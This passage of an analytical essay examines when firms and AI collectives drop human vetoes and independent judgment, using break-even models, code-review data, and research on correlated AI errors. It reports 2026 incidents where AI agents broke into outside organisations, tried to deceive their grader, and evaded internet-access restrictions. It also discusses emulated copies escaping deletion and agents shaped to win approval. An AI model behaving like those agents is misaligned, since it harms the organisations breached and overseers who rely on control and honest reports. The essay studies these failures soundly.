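where p_H is the chance of such a failure in each human generation and c_H is the cost of independence. If the failure chance is 6% and independence costs 30%, 20% of people stay independent. But people also need that independence to restrict misbehaving AI. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, effective control requires 40%, so selection leaves people half as independent as they need to be. More reliable AI makes the shortfall larger, because people have less reason to prepare for a failure.

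Lo and Zhao's model concerns AI lineages, not firms or states, and they note that it leaves out selection through human organisations. They describe the thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Selection on the human side takes generations, but a manager can cut a training budget in an afternoon. A similar trade-off may exist at Birch, which could save money every year if it stopped training dispatchers to run a depot by hand. If the software fails only once a decade, rivals that made the same saving could win many contracts before it does.

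### Loyal copies

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers collectives whose members never want to refuse what is asked of them. A whole brain emulation is a hypothetical computer model that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's job. Anyone with enough hardware could copy it. Shulman argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group.

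Part of the advantage comes from being able to delete copies. A firm could save an emulation when it was rested and alert, make a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Copies that wanted to go on living would try to escape, but loyal ones would accept deletion. A group could also train thousands of copies in different ways and delete all but the best.

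Even a small advantage could then be decisive. If emulations are cheap to copy, their numbers will grow until wages barely cover the cost of running them, and a slightly more productive lineage can outbid the others for computers. A country could ban the practice, but if economies doubled every few weeks, as Shulman supposes they might, rivals without a ban would soon be far richer and better armed. A group of loyal copies could also accept losing 90% of its members in a war, since it could replace them afterwards.

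No one in such a group has to override anyone, because the copies agree to their own deletion. But the group has tested them for loyalty, trained them to be more loyal and replaced them before their values could change. A copy that could not realistically have refused has not consented in the sense used here. Ordinary people in the same country would be affected too. Shulman imagines copies of one trusted mind staffing the army, the police and the civil service, perhaps with one copy watching each resident. He notes that they could enforce a liberal constitution as easily as a dictatorship, but in either case citizens could no longer count on officials who might refuse an order.

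In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson accepts that shared values can help people coordinate but doubts that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Successful organisations usually demand much more loyalty in a small team than across a whole nation, which suggests that loyalty is hard to maintain on a large scale. Copies that do different jobs also learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned. A group that keeps returning to one saved mind would lose much of that learning and innovate less.

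Hanson also thinks that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains without any special devotion. An emulation could agree, before anyone copied it, that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its computer. This is a good objection to very large superorganisms, but it does little for the members, because a copy bound by such a contract has no more leverage than one bound by loyalty. Hanson does expect many workers to be copies of the same highly trained emulation, and to coordinate somewhat better as a result.

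Firms can already copy and delete AI agents, so some of Shulman's argument applies without emulations, but ensuring that the agents are loyal is harder. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents spent much of their effort trying to understand or deceive the system that graded them. Agents can evidently work together on a large scale without serving the firm that runs them, though many in this case didn't take part.

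### Giving up abilities voluntarily

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how people might lose control of their lives without anyone taking it from them. In its "Mindless Outsourcers" scenario, emulated people first pay specialised programs to do their arithmetic, later to handle language, and finally to make decisions about their own lives. People who still do these things themselves are like those who knit their own cardigans, and more efficient rivals gradually displace them. The result may be a rich and complex economy with no conscious beings in it.

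In Bostrom's other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers stay conscious but do repetitive work without end. Humour, art and friendship survive in people today partly because they were once useful, and Bostrom sees no guarantee that they will stay useful.

He doesn't predict either outcome. A program that handles language may work well only with the decision-making program it was developed with, so bundles of abilities about the size of a human mind could be the most efficient. He aims to show that we can't rely on evolution to preserve what we value.

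Members of a collective can become subordinated by outsourcing their decisions to AI, even if no one overrides them. A driver might let an app choose her shifts, then negotiate her pay, then decide whether she should accept Birch's new rules. Each step could be sensible. But if she can no longer judge the terms, her right to refuse them is of little use to her, and leaving Birch wouldn't restore her ability to judge.

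According to Bostrom, people who are outcompeted could either lose their resources and die out or survive in comfort while controlling an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. Kulveit and colleagues similarly distinguish absolute from relative disempowerment. In the milder case, people might be richer than they are now, so they would not see their incomes fall as a warning that they were losing influence.

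### Dependence in 2025 and 2026

AI laboratories are trying to depend less on people in their own research. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, according to Lo and Zhao, OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about fluid flow. That number shows how many agents a laboratory can put on one task, but not how much they did without human help.

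Lo and Zhao also describe using ChatGPT and Claude on their own paper to check and extend the model, derive several of the results, search the literature and prepare drafts. The idea and the framework were their own, and they reviewed and edited the AI systems' output. A research assistant might otherwise have done much of the work they gave to the AI systems, so assistants may lose leverage before the people who direct the research do.

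Most businesses had changed much less by 2025. Only a minority of American firms told the Census Bureau that year they used AI. In a McKinsey survey the same year, 23% of respondents said their organisations were expanding their use of AI agents, and 39% reported some effect on operating profit. Adoption has probably grown since then. But a firm can use AI and still need all its staff, so adoption figures tend to overstate how far firms' dependence on staff has fallen.

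Employment data suggest that young workers felt the effect first. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found a 13% relative decline in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. Employment of more experienced workers in the same jobs held steady or grew. Interest rates and earlier over-hiring may explain some gaps like this. Still, cutting recruitment is the easiest way for a firm to reduce its need for people, because applicants have no labour or inside knowledge to withhold from it. Over time, it would also leave the firm with fewer experienced staff who could tell when the software was wrong.

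## Does removing human vetoes make a collective perform better?

A firm that needs its staff less can take away their vetoes more easily. Whether it gains by doing so depends on how often staff catch mistakes, how often they block good decisions and how much their time costs.

### The break-even rule

A veto pays when the losses it prevents exceed the cost of review, delay and good decisions wrongly blocked. For a single decision, this means:

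p·d·L > r + (1 − p)·f·k

On the left, p is the chance that the decision is bad, d is the share of bad decisions that reviewers catch, and L is the loss from a bad decision. On the right, r is the cost of reviewing one decision, including the delay, f is the share of good decisions that reviewers wrongly block, and k is the cost of each wrong block.

Suppose Alder's software makes 1,000 decisions a day and its dispatchers can veto any of them. Each review costs $2, each bad decision costs $500, and each good decision wrongly blocked costs $20. The dispatchers catch 60% of the bad decisions and wrongly block 1% of the good ones.

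| Bad decisions | Dispatchers review | Losses prevented | Cost of review | Cost of wrong blocks | Daily result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Everything | $3,000 | $2,000 | $198 | +$802 |
| 0.3% | Everything | $900 | $2,000 | $199 | −$1,299 |
| 1% | Riskiest tenth | $2,400 | $200 | $18 | +$2,182 |
| 0.3% | Riskiest tenth | $720 | $200 | $20 | +$500 |

If 1% of decisions are bad, reviewing everything gains Alder about $800 a day. If better software cuts that to 0.3%, the same review loses about $1,300 a day, although the dispatchers are as good at their jobs as before. Review breaks even when about 0.73% of decisions are bad.

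The last two rows assume that the riskiest tenth of decisions contains 80% of the bad ones. Reviewing only that tenth still gains about $500 a day with the better software. The review would pay for itself even if Alder predicted risk less well and that tenth contained only about a quarter of the bad decisions.

These sums can mislead a firm if its worst mistakes are rare. Suppose one bad decision in 10,000 sends a fuel tanker through a crowded town and costs $10 million. With three bad decisions a day, such an accident would happen about once every nine years. Reviewing everything would then gain Alder about $500 a day on average, but in most years its accounts would show a loss of $1,300 a day from reviewing. A rival without dispatchers could look better managed for most of a decade. Alder might drop the veto, or go out of business, before the accident that would have justified it.

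### Experiments on people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments on whether people and AI do better together than apart, mostly using older kinds of AI. On average, the combinations did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. They did worse than the better of the two on decision-making tasks, and their results were significantly better on content-creation tasks. Combining people and AI helped where the people were better than the AI and hurt where the AI was better.

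The results behind that average changed over time. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the analysis showed no overall effect among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, covering 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Human–AI combinations did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combinations did worse than the better of the two, person or AI, by 0.35 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, the average combination falls at about the 36th percentile of the better performer's results.

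AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. They also included only peer-reviewed work, which tends to test models that are no longer the best available.

These results give only limited support for taking people out wherever AI is better. The experiments cover many kinds of joint work, some of which, such as editing an AI's essay, don't involve a veto. A firm also has to predict whether its people or its software will do better, while the researchers could compare them afterwards. Picking the winner afterwards also slightly overstates its performance, because some winners were lucky. And a veto can lower the average quality of decisions but still be worth keeping because it stops a few very damaging ones.

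Combinations did better when people and AI divided the work. This fits the arithmetic of reviewing only the riskiest tenth, although the comparison is exploratory and doesn't establish cause.

At least one AI laboratory divides its research between people and AI in a similar way. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, these include tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. But directing an agent differs from vetoing its decisions, so the milestone doesn't show how much a veto affects performance.

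Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI's claim also rests on the company's own metrics. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that these figures measure how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

### Code review as a bottleneck

Code review at software firms is an example of a real veto. A programmer who wants to change a product's code submits a pull request, and a colleague usually has to approve it before the change goes in. AI has made writing code much faster, but people still read at the same speed.

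*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output of approved pull requests within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2.

The company's total volume of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The company kept up by relying on software to do much of the reviewing:

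| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Together, these figures imply that roughly nine times as many changes went in without any human review. People also commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, so reviewers were doing more, but the human veto covered a smaller share of the work.

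Quality did not visibly suffer. Developers later reversed a slightly smaller share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but point out that such measures miss security incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. The company also didn't randomly choose which changes to leave unreviewed. If it exempted the safest ones, the results support selective review more than abolishing review.

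Evidence from other firms is mixed. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from the software vendor Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review time rose by 91% and bug counts by 9%. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. At their company, He and colleagues found no such increase, though AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to approval.

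A few firms have gone further. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Online discussion of the policy was divided, and some developers criticised the quality of the company's published code.

Automated review can make a human veto unprofitable even when mistakes are fairly common. Suppose Alder adds a nearly free machine check that catches 40% of bad decisions and never blocks a good one. If 1% of decisions are bad, six bad ones a day still reach the dispatchers. The dispatchers catch 60% of those, which prevents $1,800 of losses, but the veto costs about $2,190. It now loses about $390 a day, where it used to gain $800. The machine check is worth less if it misses the same mistakes as the software that made the decision. But a firm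 that values review highly can still decide that it no longer needs people to do it.

### When firms keep people in charge

Economists and management theorists have tried to work out more generally when a firm will hand over authority. Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, argue that AI replaces a person at a task if and only if:

Cₐ + λRₐ < Cₕ + λRₕ

C is the cost of the AI (a) or the human (h), R is the risk each brings, and λ is how heavily the firm weighs risk. For AI, the risk includes errors, legal exposure and damage to the firm's reputation.

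Suppose a dispatcher costs Alder $200 a shift and brings $60 of risk, while the software costs $10 and brings $300 of risk. If Alder gives risk a weight of one, the dispatcher has the lower total, at $260 against $310. If the software's risk falls to $240, its total falls to $250 and it takes over the whole job. The switch is abrupt because the model assigns each task to whichever option has the lowest total.

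If AI is cheaper than people for all of the work, a law requiring people to do at least a tenth of it results in them doing exactly a tenth.

Banerjee and Singh offer a theory without data, and it describes replacing humans better than it describes removing their vetoes. In the basic model, each option's risk is fixed regardless of who does the rest of the work, so the model cannot represent a dispatcher who makes the software safer by checking it.

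Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, do model checking. In their account, a firm automates a task if automation costs less than a worker's wage, and checks the result if checking costs less than the budget it has for that. This gives four kinds of task:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | AI does the work and people check it | AI does the work unchecked |
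| **Expensive to automate** | People do the work, and others can check it | People do the work, and nobody can readily check it |

The cost of checking is:

w × t / S

Here w is the wage, t is how long it takes to find out whether a decision was right, and S is the reviewers' accumulated experience. Alder learns within hours whether a route made a delivery late. It may take two years to learn that a maintenance schedule was wearing out the brakes, which makes the schedule much more expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use AI for tasks that are expensive to check anyway, because the firms profit immediately while much of the risk falls on others.

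They also expect experience to become scarcer. In their model, it settles at:

S* = (routine work + practice) / d

where work and practice are shares of people's time and d is the rate at which experience fades. Suppose staff spend 40% of their time on routine work and 10% on simulated practice, and d is 0.1. Experience settles at 5. If automation halves the routine work, experience falls to 3 and checking becomes two-thirds more expensive. The firm can prevent this by raising practice to 30% of staff time, though rivals may save money by skipping it.

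### The decline of oversight skills

In that model, people gain no experience from checking. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who supervises an AI agent does less of the underlying work and gradually loses the skill to judge it. The agent also produces plans and results faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. Since most requests are harmless, people start approving them without much thought. When a rare dangerous request arrives, the supervisor is out of practice and not paying close attention.

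The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Mitchell and colleagues extend her argument to AI agents, and add that poor oversight may make the agents worse. If developers treat each approval as a sign of success, training can favour agents whose plans are easy to approve over agents whose plans are right.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) provide one of the clearer measurements of skill loss. They compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI before and after their clinics began using it for some patients. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after. The researchers didn't assign AI at random, so other changes at the clinics could explain part of the drop.

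A similar proportional decline at Alder would reduce the share of bad decisions its dispatchers catch from 60% to 47%. If 1% of decisions were bad, reviewing every decision would then gain only about $150 a day, and it would lose money if dispatchers caught less than 44% of the bad ones. Alder might then conclude that human judgment had never been worth much, even though its own way of working had weakened that judgment.

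Firms can slow the decline. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers write down their own decision before seeing the AI's, regularly do the work without AI, and take breaks or rotate between tasks. A firm can also plant known mistakes and count how many its reviewers catch, which would give Alder a direct estimate of d in the break-even rule. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results against the reviewers.

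People may also adapt, just as they learned which search results to trust. Mitchell and colleagues reply that judging a web page is much easier than following an agent through dozens of actions in real time. That seems right, but much of their evidence on AI agents comes from early studies and developers' accounts of their own experience. It's unclear how quickly oversight skills decline, or how much practice would preserve them.

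### The agent incidents of 2026

AI laboratories had their own failures of oversight in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Later that month, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during evaluations it had set up incorrectly.

Both laboratories lost time as a result. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported pausing part of its training for two weeks and holding back its largest planned training run until late August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted some tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused more work after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October because, in internal tests, it did not reliably stay within its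 authorised limits.

Laboratories release new models every few months, so these are substantial setbacks. They count against the idea that the collective with the least oversight always moves fastest. But they don't show that human approval of each step would have prevented the incidents, or that it would have been practical. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that the agents in the July incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One person spending ten seconds on each would have needed about 24 eight-hour days to read them.

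The incidents are better evidence for limiting what agents can access and for giving someone the power to stop the whole system quickly. Alder's depot staff can stop the system this way. Keeping that power adds very little work on an ordinary day, because nobody has to review every decision.

### Who bears the losses

The laboratories lost training time and delayed products because of these incidents, but the organisations their agents had entered also had to investigate and secure their own systems. Without figures for both, we can't tell what share of the burden fell on the laboratories.

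That share can determine whether a firm keeps a veto. Suppose 1% of Alder's decisions are bad, but Alder pays only $200 of each $500 loss and other road users pay the rest. Reviewing every decision still saves everyone combined about $800 a day, but it now leaves Alder about $1,000 a day worse off. Alder would have to bear at least 73% of the losses for the veto to pay for itself. Catalini and colleagues recommend making firms liable for such harm, or requiring them to insure against it, because a firm that expects to pay for mistakes will spend more on finding them.

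Some of the losses can fall on members. If a driver refuses to start a sixteenth hour at the wheel, he may prevent a crash, and he gets to sleep. A crash would appear in Birch's accounts, but the driver's exhaustion might not. On nights when he would have arrived safely, Birch would record his refusal as wrongly blocking a good decision. Competition can therefore favour vetoes that protect the trucks while removing those that mainly protect the drivers. A firm might keep a well-paid team to review its riskiest routes but give its drivers no right to refuse them.

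## What does a collective lose when its members stop judging independently?

A team of reviewers catches more errors than one reviewer only if its members miss different errors. Suppose twenty dispatchers at Alder estimate how long the drive on the mountain road will take in snow. Some will guess too high and others too low, and the average will usually be closer to the actual time than most of the guesses. But if all twenty have already seen the software's estimate, they may all be wrong in the same direction, in which case averaging won't help.

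### Averages of correlated judgments

Suppose each judge's error has variance σ², a measure of how widely the errors scatter, and any two judges' errors have correlation r. The variance of the average of n judgments is 1/n² times the sum of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². This simplifies to:

σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

The table gives the results for 100 judges.

| Correlation (r) | Variance of the average, compared with one judge | Number of independent judges who would do as well |
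|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10.9% | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 80.2% | 1.2 |

With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred judges are worth about two independent ones. Adding judges can't bring the variance below r, so at that point Alder would gain more by lowering the correlation to 0.4 than by hiring another thousand dispatchers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the effective number of judges to the statistician Leslie Kish's 1965 work. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a similar limit for equally correlated AI models, whose combined error rate need not fall to zero however many a firm adds.

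The formula covers only the scatter among estimates. If every dispatcher underestimates a snow delay by an hour, so does the average. Crowds may also be overrated. According to *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a crowd's advantage over one randomly chosen forecaster is often modest, and people may mostly remember the striking successes.

### Knowledge of time and place

People differ in what they know as well as in the mistakes they make. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued against central economic planning because much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". One example is a shipper who earns his living by filling the otherwise empty journeys of tramp steamers. Hayek thought such knowledge could not reach a central authority as statistics, because statisticians lump together things whose small differences may matter. Society can use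 it only if the person who has it makes the decision or actively cooperates in it. He conceded that a body of well-chosen experts might do better with scientific knowledge.

Cheap sensors and software weaken part of this argument, because they can pass on such details without first reducing them to statistics. But sensors measure only what someone thought to measure. A driver who smells hot brakes has to decide to mention it, and he may keep quiet if stopping would get him penalized for lateness. A firm that overrides its drivers can therefore lose information even when doing so gets every truck out on time.

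Hayek was comparing whole economies, though, and most firms in a market economy plan their own work centrally. He also admired prices because they let strangers coordinate without anyone's permission. His argument supports letting people act on what they know, but only sometimes supports letting them stop others from acting.

### Do diverse groups beat the best individuals?

Lu Hong and Scott Page claimed in 2004 that a diverse group of problem-solvers can beat a group of the best individual ones. In their simulation, 2,000 positions around a circle each have a random value, and each problem-solver looks for the highest. It tries three step sizes between 1 and 20 in a fixed order, moves whenever a step leads to a higher value, and stops when none does. In a group, one solver can continue from where another got stuck. Ten solvers chosen at random did better as a group than the ten that scored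 highest alone, because the top ten tended to get stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also stated a theorem. It assumes that every solver sometimes gets stuck, that some other solver can always improve on an answer short of the best, and that one solver is better than the rest. Under these conditions, if the pool of solvers is big enough, a large enough group drawn from it at random will almost certainly beat an equally large group of its top scorers.

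Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), showed that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. Suppose there are six kinds of solver. Fifty random draws will almost certainly include all six, which together always find the answer. The best fifty out of 10,000 draws will all be copies of the single best solver, so they get stuck wherever it does. The theorem compares six different solvers with one solver copied fifty times. Thompson says employers can learn nothing about hiring from this, because job applicants aren't identical copies of one another.

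AI agents, however, can be copied. If a firm gives a problem to fifty instances of the highest-scoring model, those instances resemble Thompson's second group, although random variation between runs means they are not identical. Her objection to applying the theorem to people is therefore much weaker for AI agents.

Thompson also reran the simulation and found that groups with the greatest possible diversity, by Hong and Page's measure, did worse than the median random group. She therefore credited Hong and Page's result to randomness. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that whether diversity explains the result depends on how one measures it. Hong and Page's measure treats the steps 1, 2, 3 and the steps 3, 1, 2 as completely different, though they contain the same numbers. The lists that Thompson printed from one run fit Singer's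 view. Her ten best solvers together use only 10 of the 20 possible step sizes, while her ten random solvers use 19.

Patrick Grim and colleagues (2019) found that Hong and Page's result depends on how random the problem is, and that experts can do better when a method that works in one place tends to work elsewhere. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) rejects Page's answer to Thompson and presents a rival theorem in which ability beats diversity. This research doesn't justify replacing Alder's best dispatchers with randomly chosen ones, but Alder has some reason to avoid a team whose members all learned the job from the same person.

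### Distinct and accountable members

Psychologists have more direct evidence about human groups. Ainsworth, Baumeister and Vohs summarise their review of it in *Differentiation of individual selves facilitates group-level benefits of ultrasociality* (2016), a reply to Gowdy and Krall's comparison of human farming societies with ant colonies. Groups did better when their members kept distinct roles and were individually accountable for their work. When members blended into the group, they tended to loaf and failed to pool what they knew. The reply attributes the better results to accountability, responsibility and independent judgment, but gives no figures for how much each contributes.

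Members of a group can be distinct without being free. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that a group that can identify each person's contribution can also reward and punish people more precisely, which makes them easier to control. Birch knows who drove every truck and how fast, so its drivers have little chance to loaf. The company could get much of the benefit of accountability without letting anyone refuse an instruction. It would find independent judgment harder to get this way, because a driver who expects to lose his job for disagreeing has good reason to agree.

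### Correlated errors among AI models

A collective might do without independent people if different AI models gave it the same variety of judgment, which depends on whether the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies. Some wrong answers are tempting, so people might share many of these errors too.

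A majority vote doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the models that were wrong usually gave the same answer as one another.

Shared errors can also make it harder to leave a firm. Kim and colleagues simulated twenty employers with the same pool of applicants, each using a randomly chosen model to pick a quarter of them for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if every employer had chosen at random. Accurate recruiters would also agree about unsuitable applicants, so the gap overstates the harm from shared errors. Still, if Birch's software rates a driver poorly, other hauliers' software may too.

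A figure for forecasting sounds much higher but is less informative. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that the errors of three older models on 568 yes-or-no questions had an average correlation of 0.77, and concluded that the models amounted to one oracle with some noise. But it measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. If two forecasters independently picked probabilities at random on questions that turn out "yes" half the time, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75, because the shared outcome adds a variance of 1/4 to both errors and each random pick adds only 1/12. A correlation of 0.77 therefore doesn't show that the models make similar forecasts.

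Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how often 38 models fail together, correcting for chance agreement. To estimate how differently two models produce text, they measured how much a compression program saves by compressing the models' answers together. On a scale where zero is chance, shared failure was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different. It barely varied with differences in the meaning of the models' answers, from 0.141 at one end of the range to 0.139 at the other. A firm that picks two models because their advice sounds different may therefore get little protection against both failing together.

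### Similar answers to open questions

Researchers disagree about how alike models are when a question has no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found that answers from different models had an average similarity of 71–82%, as scored by software that compares the texts' meanings. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river.

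*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that any two answers to the same request will look similar. Even answers with different ideas scored about 70% for similarity. This doesn't explain all of the effect, because 61% of the pairs that Jiang and colleagues drew from single models scored above 80%, compared with 20–32% of pairs with different ideas. Four-fifths of the answers about time from 15 newer models still mentioned a river, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may just be copying a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but gave up because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

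*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares answers from 23 models with human answers in 13 languages and finds that the similarity is widespread. Rewording a request can increase variety, but Schaeffer and colleagues found clearer evidence that it changed the texts than that it increased the number of distinct ideas.

### AI and the range of human ideas

People who use AI may also start to resemble one another. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an early and extreme case in which only 6% of ChatGPT's ideas for toys were unique, while all of the human ideas were.

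In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) tested when the narrowing happens. They asked 644 people for metaphors about experiences such as a boring class. Some worked alone, some first saw five metaphors written by AI, and others wrote their own metaphor before AI suggested explanations for it. The metaphors became more alike when AI supplied the ideas. When AI only helped with the explanations, the metaphors stayed about as varied as before, although the explanations drifted towards a common style.

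The researchers also replaced the writers with AI personas that had the same ages, languages and backgrounds. The best set of personas produced only 75% as much variety as people working alone. These results come from one short creative task in a preprint, and the writers used GPT-4o, already an old model, so newer systems might do better.

AI's ideas generally raised individual writers' ratings but made the group's work less varied. A dispatcher may likewise look better if she starts from the software's plan. If Alder wants her to record her own decision first, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for reviewers, it may have to reward her, since the firm gets most of the benefit.

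Mixing different AI models brings some benefit. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found that the best combination of five forecasts from a pool of five models used four of the models. Losing Grok 4, which was only the third most accurate model on its own, lowered the combination's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100, while losing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. The researchers work for a forecasting company, tested only 113 questions and reported no margins of error.

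In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), groups of people and AI agents beat groups of only people or only AI agents. Groups that mixed two different AI models also benefited, but did worse overall than the groups that included people. So a collective can get part of the diversity it needs by combining different AI models, but at present it probably gets more by keeping some people.

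### Independent judgment without power

A collective can use its members' judgment without giving them a veto. The forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction website, have no power over the events they predict. In Spiro's data, their combined forecasts still had an average squared error of 0.084, about half that of the best AI model, though the people could follow the news and the models could not. A firm could similarly poll its staff anonymously and pay them for accuracy without being bound by their answers.

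Independent judgment needs protection from pressure. Suppose the errors of Birch's twenty dispatchers have a pairwise correlation of 0.1. The variance of their average error is then 14.5% of a single dispatcher's. If Birch starts dismissing people who contradict the software and the correlation rises to 0.8, that figure becomes 81%. Birch still pays twenty people, but averaging their judgments is now only slightly better than relying on one. An override that punishes dissent can have this effect even if nobody intends it.

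A collective can also lose the benefit of what its members know by letting them speak and then overruling them. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol advised against launching in the cold, because rubber seals in the booster rockets might fail. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The seals failed and seven people died. The disaster shows that asking for independent advice is of little use if the people in charge feel free to ignore it when it is inconvenient. One disaster is not evidence of how often such warnings are right, because overruled warnings that prove needless rarely become famous.

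The value of independent judgment is therefore a strong reason to protect members from punishment and a weaker reason to give them vetoes. In practice, the two are connected. Birch can promise to keep a survey anonymous, but drivers have more reason to believe it if they have a union that could penalize Birch for breaking the promise.

### Search, forecasting and execution

The value of disagreement depends on the task. In a search, ten teams can try ten approaches, and the collective needs only one to succeed. In forecasting, differing errors partly cancel. Differences matter at least as much when the task is to detect failures. If two checkers each miss 10% of faults, together they miss 1% when their misses are independent and 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5. If they always miss the same faults, together they still miss 10%, and the second checker catches nothing that the first missed.

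Unity matters more in other work. Drivers leaving a depot need to agree on an exit gate more than they need to pick the best one. A mediocre timetable that everyone follows can work better than several excellent ones followed by different people. When a bridge closes, a quick decision may also do more good than a better one an hour later. Many collectives need both diversity and unity, so they could invite argument while they plan and demand obedience once they act. This would keep most of the benefits of diversity, but the collective would still override members when refusing matters most to them.

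Competition may also weed out uniform collectives too late, for example only after the rare tanker accident that would have justified Alder's veto. Yong, Groome and Tan argue in *The sterile society* (2026) that intense competition rewards whatever scores best on short-run measures and removes the variety people need to adapt later. They offer examples from football to academic publishing, but no new data.

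Suppose uniform software lets Birch grow two percentage points a year faster than Alder, but each year there is a 5% chance of a shared fault that halves Birch's business. Over twenty years, faster growth alone would put Birch about 49% ahead, but a single fault would leave it behind Alder. There is a 60% chance that no fault occurs in the first ten years, by which time Birch is 22% ahead and Alder may have copied it. If both firms use the same software, a fault hits them equally, so competition doesn't favour either one.

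Something similar happened to American corn. From the 1950s, seed companies increasingly bred hybrids with a trait that made some plants produce no pollen, so they didn't have to pay workers to remove the tassels by hand. By 1970 about 85% of the crop carried the trait, which also made the plants vulnerable to a new strain of fungus. The fungus destroyed about 15% of that year's harvest. The companies had saved money for well over a decade before the loss hit nearly all of them at once.

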